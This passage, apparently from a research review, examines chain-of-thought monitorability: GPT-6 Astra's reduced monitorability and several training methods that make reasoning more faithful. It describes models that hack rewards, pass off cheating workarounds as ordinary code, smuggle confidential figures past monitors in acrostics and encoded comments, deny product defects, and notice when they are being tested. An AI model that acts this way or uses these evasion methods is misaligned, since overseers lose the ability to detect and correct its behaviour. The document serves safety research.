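All 13 reasoning models that OpenAI tested scored low, with the frontier models scoring between 0.1% and 15.4%. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction and then continued to break it. Telling them that someone was monitoring them raised compliance only slightly. Larger models did better, but control weakened with longer reasoning and with training. The score of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on maths.

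Controllability can serve as a warning because it measures an ability, whether or not the model has any reason to use it. If the score rises, a developer has time to develop other safeguards before the model starts to hide anything. But the test is only a proxy, because writing in lowercase is not the same as concealing a plan. OpenAI says the suite may overestimate or underestimate the control that matters.

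A low score does not guarantee good monitorability either. In UK AISI's experiments, a KL penalty made models less likely to disclose their hacks, whether or not they could follow instructions about their reasoning.

### GPT-6 Astra reversed the trend

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists a decrease in monitorability relative to GPT-5.6 Sol among the most important facts about the release. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company compares controllability among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, because longer ones are harder to control:

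| Model | Instructions followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

In one example, the models were asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. GPT-5.6 Sol discussed the restriction and then the likely answer, William Clark. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly.

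Comparing texts of similar length is reasonable, but it does not make the models fully comparable, because Astra usually writes less and so may reach 750 tokens on different questions than the other models do. UK AISI's own test also found a large increase, from 48% for Sol to 93% for Astra, and confirmed that control weakens over longer stretches of reasoning.

The controllability of Astra's reasoning rose during reinforcement learning. OpenAI had not seen this in previous models and is still investigating the cause. In the OLMo run, controllability had fallen, so a developer relying on an early measurement cannot assume which way it will change with more reinforcement learning.

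### How monitorable is Astra's reasoning?

OpenAI tested monitorability with the suite from Guan and colleagues, plus three environments of its own. GPT-5.6 Sol acted as the monitor and saw different parts of the record:

| What the monitor could read, besides the prompt | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap for longer texts |
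| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Chain of thought, actions and outputs | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the gap in the first row comes from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly empty. A larger share of short chains can lower the overall score even if chains of any given length are as informative as before. The admission rate fell in a similar way in the earlier example with familiar and unfamiliar questions.

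When both models ran at medium reasoning effort, Astra wrote much less than Sol and scored lower on almost every test. The shorter reasoning explains much of the decline, but the decline still matters because a supervisor has to work with the reasoning that the model actually writes. Running Astra at a higher effort setting would recover some of the loss but would use more computation.

Reasoning length does not fully explain why Astra is less monitorable than Sol. In one test, a patient's opinion included with a health question shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning presented what looked like an independent medical argument. In this test and in another on destructive actions, Astra was less monitorable than Sol even when its reasoning was longer. On impossible coding tasks with short reasoning, Astra often described cheating workarounds as ordinary code organisation, while Sol's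 reasoning was more open about bypassing the constraint. OpenAI does not consider Astra's wording necessarily deliberate, and attributes most of the gap on these coding tasks to the monitor's threshold for treating text as suspicious.

Using Sol as the monitor may also have favoured Sol, if models are better at interpreting reasoning in their own style. Repeating the test with another developer's model as the monitor would help settle this, since Young's comparison showed that the choice of monitor can change how models rank.

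Only part of the improvement in the second row is a real gain in openness. On the health questions that included a patient's opinion, Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often. In SHADE-Arena, Astra scored better because it was worse at hiding what it had done. Both models smuggled out the same confidential figures, but Astra usually hid them in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics and image captions.

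OpenAI also tested how well the models could evade monitoring when told to. Astra was generally better at this than Sol, mainly on tasks that need little written reasoning.

### Fewer flags from a less monitorable model

OpenAI released Astra partly because other tests suggested that it misbehaves less. In one, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra and Sol continue them in a simulation. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol.

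A lower flag rate can mean less misbehaviour or less detection, as Zhou and Tao's experiments showed. If Astra had misbehaved as often as Sol, the monitor's detection rate for Astra would have had to be only 47% (34/73) of its rate for Sol. A drop that large seems unlikely, because much of what OpenAI counts as serious, such as deleting data without approval, is visible in the model's actions. A smaller drop could still have exaggerated the improvement. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

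### Why did Astra become harder to monitor?

OpenAI attributes the decline mostly to shorter, less informative reasoning, and says that Astra seems to have less tendency and less need to put its reasoning into words. UK AISI's results support the claim that Astra has less need to. It found that, without a chain of thought, Astra had a 50% chance of solving a maths problem that would take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. UK AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure.

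A change in the model's design might have contributed. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass their internal state through the same layers several times before producing a token. This means they can carry out more steps in sequence without writing anything. He and colleagues' argument that some tasks need written steps depends on the number of layers a forward pass goes through, which looping effectively increases.

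OpenAI says it is quite confident that architectural changes do not explain the rise in controllability. That statement does not cover the ability to solve problems without reasoning, which looping should help most. OpenAI also found that the two abilities increased together, so they may share a cause, or one may have helped the other. Training a looped and an unlooped version of the same model on the same data would show how much looping matters.

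Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, which could lead other companies to adopt the technique and extend it until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps. OpenAI says it will not accept further losses of monitoring beyond an unspecified limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

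### What should developers disclose?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proposes four indicators that developers could report. Naturalness and faithfulness concern the quality of the reasoning, while detection and uplift concern how effective monitoring is. The paper also calls on developers to give outside researchers access to chains of thought. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them reported all four indicators, but each indicator had been reported by at least one of them.

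Uplift is a useful measure in Astra's case if it means how much a monitor gains from reading the reasoning. Astra scored lower than Sol when the monitor could see everything and higher when it could see only the actions. The difference between those two scores, which is what the chain of thought adds, was therefore smaller for Astra than for Sol. Someone who looked only at the improved action-only score would miss this.

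It can be hard for outside testers to get full access to a model's reasoning. Apollo Research tested Astra for deception over three days and could see the model's chain of thought on two of them. It had no such access to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare some results with GPT-5.5 instead. UK AISI found that up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing on long simulated cyber tasks, which would undermine any monitor that relied on them.

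The four indicators would probably not have exposed the accidental grading. OpenAI's monitorability score stayed fairly constant through the affected training, and the company found the error only when it checked what its graders could read. Developers could publish the results of such a check alongside the scores, including the share of episodes in which any part of the reward calculation had access to the reasoning.

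## Can training preserve or restore a faithful chain of thought?

A developer who discovers that graders can read the reasoning can cut off their access, but this does not restore reasoning that has already become less informative or fix a flawed reward that never depended on the reasoning. Several groups have therefore tried to train models to write more informative chains of thought, either during reinforcement learning or afterwards as a repair. Ordinary training sometimes makes chains of thought more informative too, as the later instruction-following stage did in Xiong and colleagues' study.

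### Telling the model what the reward favours

When Yan and Hewitt trained models on misspecified rewards, the models' reasoning was mostly about the prompt, which did not mention what the reward favoured. As a remedy, Yan and Hewitt propose reward description training, which uses saved responses to identify what the reward favours and trains the model to describe it. The developer does not need to know in advance what is wrong with the reward.

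1. During an ordinary reinforcement learning run, the developer samples responses to 50 held-out prompts every 10 steps and saves them with their rewards.
2. A language model reads eight responses to each of the five prompts whose rewards varied most, arranged from low reward to high. It proposes eight descriptions of what the reward favours.
3. The developer puts each description into the original model's prompt and keeps the one that raises its reward most.
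4. Training starts again from the original model. Half the responses to each prompt come from a version that includes the description, but the model learns from all of them as if the description had not been there.

The last step teaches the model to mention the aim of the reward unprompted. When Yan and Hewitt added the description to every prompt, nearly all the reasoning mentioned the aim, whether the response earned a high or low reward, so training did not favour mentioning it. When they added the description for only half the responses, high- and low-reward responses again differed in how often their reasoning mentioned the aim.

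For the judging task, the chosen description correctly identified a preference for Gemini's answers regardless of quality. On coding, a trained model wrote in its reasoning, "We need to produce buggy solution". These are the scores with GPT-5.6 Luna as the monitor, before and after the change of method:

| Model | Task | Reward-intent g-mean² | Intervention g-mean² | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
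| gpt-oss-20b | Length | 0.30 → 0.85 | 0.31 → 0.91 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Judging | 0.01 → 0.22 | 0.01 → 0.36 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Coding | 0.26 → 0.85 | 0.27 → 0.30 | 0.67 → 0.55 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Length | 0.34 → 0.34 | 0.23 → 0.17 | 1.00 → 0.45 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Judging | 0.04 → 0.44 | 0.04 → 0.52 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Coding | 0.24 → 0.63 | 0.20 → 0.31 | 0.61 → 0.59 |
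| Nemotron | Length | 0.31 → 0.84 | 0.08 → 0.32 | 1.00 → 0.88 |
| Nemotron | Judging | 0.02 → 0.15 | 0.02 → 0.25 | 0.93 → 1.00 |
| Nemotron | Coding | 0.01 → 0.97 | 0.00 → 0.15 | 0.59 → 0.66 |
| Average | | 0.17 → 0.59 | 0.13 → 0.37 | 0.87 → 0.79 |

The improvement comes almost entirely from the monitor's true positive rate, which rose from 0.18 to 0.85 on average. The exception is gpt-oss-120b on the length task, where one score fell and the other stayed the same. Yan and Hewitt attribute this to the model hacking much less often, and a developer might well prefer less hacking to a higher score.

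The monitor also raised more false alarms. Some of those on the coding task are an artefact, because a program that failed every test did not count as a hack even if the reasoning stated an intention to write faulty code. The false alarms on the control models, which were trained on the true reward, are real. In the judging task, the control models learned to state that they were aiming for a near tie regardless of the quality of the answers, and the monitor wrongly flagged this as bias. The reward-intent score for gpt-oss-20b on this task was 0.22. If the monitor flagged 85% of the biased model's responses, its average rate across tasks, it must have correctly passed only about 26% of the control model's responses (0.22 / 0.85).

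Reward description training is most useful when a flawed reward is hard to fix, because a developer with a good description of the flaw could otherwise correct the reward. The training requires a second reinforcement learning run and hardly reduces hacking. UK AISI's results on models that reasoned openly about their hacks also suggest that teaching a model to hack knowingly may have side effects.

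The new admissions did not always contribute to the hack. Yan and Hewitt gave the reasoning to the original model and let it write the output. Reasoning from the new method raised the hack rate on coding by 28 points compared with reasoning from ordinary training. It made almost no difference on the length task, because the reasoning from ordinary training already led to overlong answers.

### Making the answer depend on the reasoning

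Yu and colleagues tried to make models need their reasoning. They chose eight puzzle tasks on which causal importance (CIR) and sufficiency (SR) had ended near zero after RLVR. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote out solutions as if teaching a student, and Qwen2.5-3B learned to imitate the reasoning but not the final answers. Ordinary RLVR followed. These are the approximate scores at the end:

| Expert examples | CIR | SR |
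|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.50 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Both scores rose during RLVR, although the reward depended only on the answer. Both fell when the model had no expert examples to imitate first. The imitation stage seems to have given the model a useful way of working, which the answer reward then reinforced. This stage needs only a small number of good solutions, but a stronger model has to write them.

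Yu and colleagues also tried adding a score to the reward, with no expert examples:

reward = task reward + α × SR, or reward = task reward + β × CIR.

To save computation, they measured CIR at every tenth of the text instead of at every token. A weight of 1 worked best for either score. Accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary RLVR, and rewarding one score usually raised the other. On tasks that the model could hardly solve at the start, the extra reward did not reliably improve accuracy, because the reward contains no information about how to solve them.

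A model could earn the SR reward by copying the question into its reasoning. Yu and colleagues checked for this with SR−, a stricter score that removes paraphrases of the question before the verifier reads the text, and the gains remained.

A model could game the CIR reward in a different way, by padding the start of its reasoning, because the score is higher the later the decisive step comes. In the earlier example, each cut before that step gave a divergence of 0.53 and the step came after a tenth of the text, so CIR was 0.05. Enough padding to move the same step to nine tenths of the way through would raise CIR to 0.9 × 0.53 = 0.48. SR rose under the CIR reward, which is some evidence that this didn't happen, because padding would not help a verifier find the answer.

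*Faithfulness as Information Flow* leaves the reward alone and changes how the model learns from it. The aim is to stop training from strengthening a direct route from the prompt to the answer that bypasses the reasoning. It compares four changes to the GRPO update:

- The update mask prevents answer tokens from attending to the prompt while the training program calculates the update. The answer can then draw on the prompt only through the reasoning.
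- The gradient mask leaves that calculation unchanged but blocks learning through the same attention links.
- CoT Gradient lets only the positions in the reasoning contribute directly to the change in weights.
- FACT disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt in a direction chosen to interfere with the answer, and trains the model to cope with the disturbance.

The code-repair experiment tested the four methods on Gemma 3 4B, which could pass the visible tests by hardcoding their answers in a lookup table. Under ordinary training, the model often did so and almost never showed the table in its reasoning. The gradient mask did not help. The other three methods made the model show the table far more often, CoT Gradient most consistently, but it still hardcoded answers.

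CoT Gradient kept open hint acknowledgement stable in a more demanding test, the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct experiment in which acknowledgement declined under ordinary training without hints. Accuracy matched that of ordinary training, and the model followed wrong hints about as often. The two masks needed too much memory to run at this model size because their memory use grows with the square of the text length.

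The study also reports implicit mentions, which reached about 90% with CoT Gradient. This measure deserves less weight because, in the study's arithmetic experiment, it counts any reasoning that contains the hinted number, and a response that follows the hint will include that number when it states its answer. In a more informative check on that experiment, the researchers changed the hinted value either in the prompt or in the reasoning and measured which change affected the answer more. The prompt increasingly dominated under ordinary training, while under CoT Gradient and the two masks, the reasoning affected the answer about as much as the prompt did, or more.

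### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, uses mutual information as a training reward. This measures how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output, beyond what the prompt already reveals. If a model starts every response with the same promise to consider every option, reading that promise doesn't help predict the answer, so it adds nothing to the mutual information.

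For each prompt x, the model writes n chains of thought z₁ to zₙ, each followed by an output. The reward for output oᵢ compares its probability after its own reasoning with its average probability after all the chains in the group:

Iᵢ = log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log [(1/n) × Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ)].

Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.1 after each of three others. The average is 0.275, so the reward is log(0.8 / 0.275) = 1.07, before an adjustment for output length. If the probability were 0.8 after all four chains, the reward would be zero. The calculation needs no monitor and no labels for good or bad behaviour, and GRPO already samples the group of chains.

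Anwar and colleagues prove that a monitor can gain from the reasoning only if this mutual information is above zero, but that a positive value does not guarantee a gain. Let Y be the property that the monitor looks for, such as whether a program cheats. When Y depends only on the output and the prompt,

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X).

The first term on the right is information about cheating, and the second is information about everything else in the output, such as variable names. Training could raise the total by raising only the second term. The calculation also uses the model's own probabilities, so a private code linking the reasoning to the output would receive as much reward as plain English.

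This first paper combined the mutual-information reward with a task reward and a monitor during reinforcement learning. One environment accepted any negative number as a correct answer to a hard maths problem. Without the mutual-information reward, a Qwen model reached 1/2 in its reasoning but answered −50, and the monitor judged the response genuine. With it, the model reached 1/2 and gave that as its answer. The correct answer was 1/5, but the model had not cheated. Anwar and colleagues report that their reward could match a baseline that used the true labels to reward reasoning when it led the monitor to the right verdict.

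In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, a separate follow-up by some of the same researchers, Anwar and colleagues use mutual information on its own, in a stage after other training. They cap the reward within each group so that training ignores differences among chains that are already informative and concentrates on the least informative ones. They also limit how far the output after a given chain of thought may move from the starting model's, which discourages the model from developing a new private code.

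They tested this as a repair on three damaged models. One was the GPT-OSS 120B checkpoint that had lost monitorability when it was trained to reason briefly. On GPQA-Diamond, the repair recovered 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the reduction in reasoning length. It recovered 42% of the loss on MMLU-Pro and 24% on AIME, although the repair had used only GPQA questions.

Another was the coding model that had learned to evade a monitor. The last column below multiplies the hack rate by the share of hacks that the monitor missed:

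| Model | Hacks | Correct solutions | Hacks caught | Other responses flagged | Missed hacks, share of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 86% | 11% | 1% | 3% | 85% |
| Mutual information only | 11% | 21% | 55% | 20% | 5% |
| With the limit on outputs | 27% | 49% | 37% | 4% | 17% |

The version without the limit had the fewest missed hacks, but about two thirds of its responses neither hacked nor solved the problem, so they presumably failed the visible tests. Only about a quarter of the responses the monitor flagged were hacks. With the limit, more than three quarters of the flagged responses were hacks and the model solved far more problems, but the monitor still missed most of the remaining hacks.

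The repair worked largely by changing the model's behaviour. Anwar and colleagues found that most of the gain in correct solutions came from the repaired model writing different reasoning, of a kind that the damaged model would also have followed with correct code. They call this replacement. They use revelation for cases where the behaviour stays the same and the reasoning exposes it. Replacement may be the better outcome for a developer, but it means that the repair alters the model's existing behaviour rather than just making it visible.

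The third damaged model had been trained on synthetic documents that taught it to conceal product defects from customers and warned it that a monitor was reading its reasoning. It denied a defect in 56% of relevant cases before the repair and 25% afterwards. The share of denials that the monitor caught rose from 40% to 93%.

Training an undamaged 7-billion-parameter model in the same way also made it easier to predict whether its answers would be unsafe. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on safe and unsafe answers) rose by 3 to 11 points across three safety benchmarks, with two monitors and with a small classifier that used the model's activations. There is weaker evidence that training made the reasoning affect the answer more. For the compressed GPT-OSS model, the share of chains with at least one passage that clearly shifted the answer rose from 37% to at most 42%, an increase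 well within the uncertainty.

### Rewarding the model for admitting an influence

Fu and colleagues trained for disclosure more directly. They built pairs of prompts that were identical except for an added influence: extra evidence, a suggested answer, pressure to perform badly on purpose, or an incentive to deceive. They compared three ways of teaching a model to describe the role of that influence.

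In supervised fine-tuning, a copy of the original model writes responses under private instructions to explain how it used or rejected the influence. A language model screens these responses, and the model in training then learns to produce them without the instructions. In on-policy self-distillation, the model in training writes its own responses. A frozen copy calculates how likely each token would be with and without the private instructions, and the model in training learns to move its reasoning towards a mixture of the two sets of probabilities.

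The third method is reinforcement learning with Qwen3.5-122B as the judge. In one call, the judge is given only the answer and checks whether the model being trained did what the influence encouraged. In another, it is given only the reasoning and checks whether the model openly based its decision on the influence.

| | Reasoning admits the influence | Reasoning does not |
|---|---|---|
| Answer follows the influence | +4 | −2 |
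| Answer does not follow it | −2 | 0 |

This reward has an awkward consequence. If the reasoning admits the influence in a share d of the responses that follow it, following earns on average

4d − 2(1 − d) = 6d − 2.

This is positive once d exceeds one third, while an honest answer that ignores the influence earns nothing. For the prompts that encourage deception or deliberate failure, training may therefore make the model misbehave more often, as long as it discloses this. The monitorability scores would not show the increase, so a developer should also track how often the model follows each influence.

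Fu and colleagues evaluated three small or medium-sized models on 12 tasks with three monitors, none of which had supplied the training reward. The upper-bound score, which gives the monitor as much credit as the data allow, rose in all 27 combinations of method, model and monitor, and the lower-bound score rose in 26. The gains ranged from almost nothing for Qwen3.5-9B to about 31 points for Mistral Small, whose upper-bound score rose from 45.8 to 76.3 with reinforcement learning and the GPT-OSS monitor. Scores on some tasks fell considerably.

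In one test, the prompt described a VPN app that was marketed as protecting privacy but collected its users' data, and suggested that honest marketing would reduce downloads. The original Qwen3.5-9B wrote that it must refuse to deceive customers, then promoted the app's privacy anyway. After training, it gave the same deceptive answer, but its reasoning linked the answer to the pressure for downloads, and the monitors now recognised that influence every time.

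### Removing text written after the answer is settled

A model often keeps writing after its reasoning contains enough to answer correctly. *Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) calls this extra text "reasoning theatre" and uses a probe, a small classifier, to remove it.

They first stop the original model after each reasoning step and make it answer. The first step after which it answers correctly is the commitment point, and every later step counts as theatre. They train the probe to recognise theatre steps from the original model's activations, then freeze both the probe and that copy of the model. During GRPO, the frozen copy reads each new response and the probe scores it. Responses with too much apparent theatre earn no reward and do not contribute to the update, even if they are correct.

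| Test | Theatre score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.006 → 0.000 | 78% → 83% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 0.267 → 0.076 | 21% → 18% |
| ToolUse (choosing software tools) | 0.527 → 0.468 | 53% → 56% |
| MMLU-Redux (general questions) | 0.016 → 0.008 | 62% → 62% |

The comparison is with ordinary GRPO, and only the fall on LiveCodeBench is clearly larger than chance would produce. On GSM8K, the reported 100% reduction is a fall from three responses out of 500 to none. Parekh and Goyal's headline rise in LiveCodeBench accuracy, from 30% to 37%, compares the highest values reached during training. The table gives the final checkpoints, where the difference is about four problems out of 131.

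A penalty on length made theatre more common on LiveCodeBench, raising the score to 0.374, so the probe does more than shorten the text. But removing theatre does not make a model more open about its reasons. The method would keep a short argument that follows a hint without mentioning it. It might also remove a useful admission that the model made after settling on the answer.

### Can a score survive being trained on?

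The objection to all these methods is that a model rewarded for a high monitorability score, or something close to it, may learn to score well without having the property the score is meant to indicate. The score is useful because developers cannot see that property directly. Zhou and Tao's results show the danger, since their monitors' scores ended near zero whether or not the model had stopped hacking.

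Fu and colleagues evaluated their models with monitors that had no part in training, which guards against tricks that fool one particular judge. Their training judge was a Qwen model, but for Mistral the largest gain from reinforcement learning appeared with GPT-OSS as the monitor, so a shared Qwen weakness cannot explain that gain. The evaluation tasks were less independent, because they came from the same four families of influence as the training tasks. A model could learn to disclose suggested answers and stated incentives but not other kinds of influence, and its scores from all three monitors would still improve. Fu and colleagues do not claim that faithfulness improved, and they did not test models instructed to conceal an influence.

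The hint experiment in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* addresses this better, because the training contained no hints. Yan and Hewitt's control models are also a useful check, because a model that always reports a behavior would score well if researchers tested only models that have it. The false alarms on the judging task show that some of the new disclosure was indiscriminate.

Another reply is to use a measure that training did not reward. Parekh and Goyal did this most thoroughly, and on LiveCodeBench they found smaller improvements on measures less similar to the probe. The probe's score fell by 72%. A GPT-4.1 judge that never saw the probe's scores found 51% of the original responses unfaithful and 27% of the new ones, a relative fall of 47%. When a judge compared pairs of responses, it found the original more padded in 57% of cases, where 50% would mean no difference. If it compared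 all 131 problems, the margin of error is about ±8.5 points. The measures define padding differently, which may explain some of the gap between their results, but we would also expect a gap if training had partly inflated the improvement in the probe's score.

Parekh and Goyal also tested the probe against fresh labels from forced answers, and it separated theatre from other reasoning perfectly before, during and after training. This is reassuring, but the probe's original separation score on held-out data was 0.928, where 1 is perfect, so the audit may have used unusually clear examples.

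The coding repair by Anwar and colleagues offers stronger evidence. Hidden tests established which programs were hacks, and neither those tests nor the monitor's verdicts entered the reward. The rise in detected hacks from 1% to 37% is therefore hard to explain as the result of training on the measure, although it comes from a model that was deliberately damaged. Because training used no monitor, the model also had no particular monitor to evade. But the mutual-information score is no longer good evidence once training has maximised it, for the same reason as any other rewarded score.

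### Costs and further training

| Method | Main extra cost | When the researchers measured the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Reward description | A second reinforcement learning run | At the end of that run |
| Expert reasoning first | Solutions from a stronger model | After RLVR with an ordinary answer reward |
| Reward for CIR or SR | Repeated forced answers, or two verifier calls per response | While the reward was active |
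| CoT Gradient | Some extra computation and memory in each update | While the change was active |
| Mutual-information repair | A separate training stage, scoring each output after every chain in its group | After that stage |
| Disclosure training | Paired prompts, plus a judge or teacher | At the checkpoint with the best validation result |
| Probe filter | A trained probe and one extra pass through a frozen model per response | After training with the filter |

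The methods require moderate extra compute, except for reward description training, which repeats the whole reinforcement learning run. The probe filter took 319 milliseconds to process a LiveCodeBench response, compared with 533 milliseconds for the update itself, and each probe took about two GPU-hours to train.

Only the gain from expert examples was tested under further training that did nothing to protect it. The mutual-information method comes closest to what a developer would want for a finished model, but Anwar and colleagues leave to future work whether its effect would survive later post-training. They also leave open whether it would withstand renewed pressure from a monitor.

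If the vestigial reasoning hypothesis is right, a model is most likely to lose admissions that don't help it reach its answer once the special reward stops, and least likely to lose steps that the answer needs. The gains from expert examples lasted through RLVR on the same puzzles, which is consistent with this, but nobody has compared the methods directly.

For such a comparison, researchers would train a repaired checkpoint and an unrepaired one for several hundred more steps, rewarding only the answer, and score both on the same questions during training. Until someone does this, a developer could make the repair the last stage before release, but would have to repeat both the repair and the measurement after every later update.
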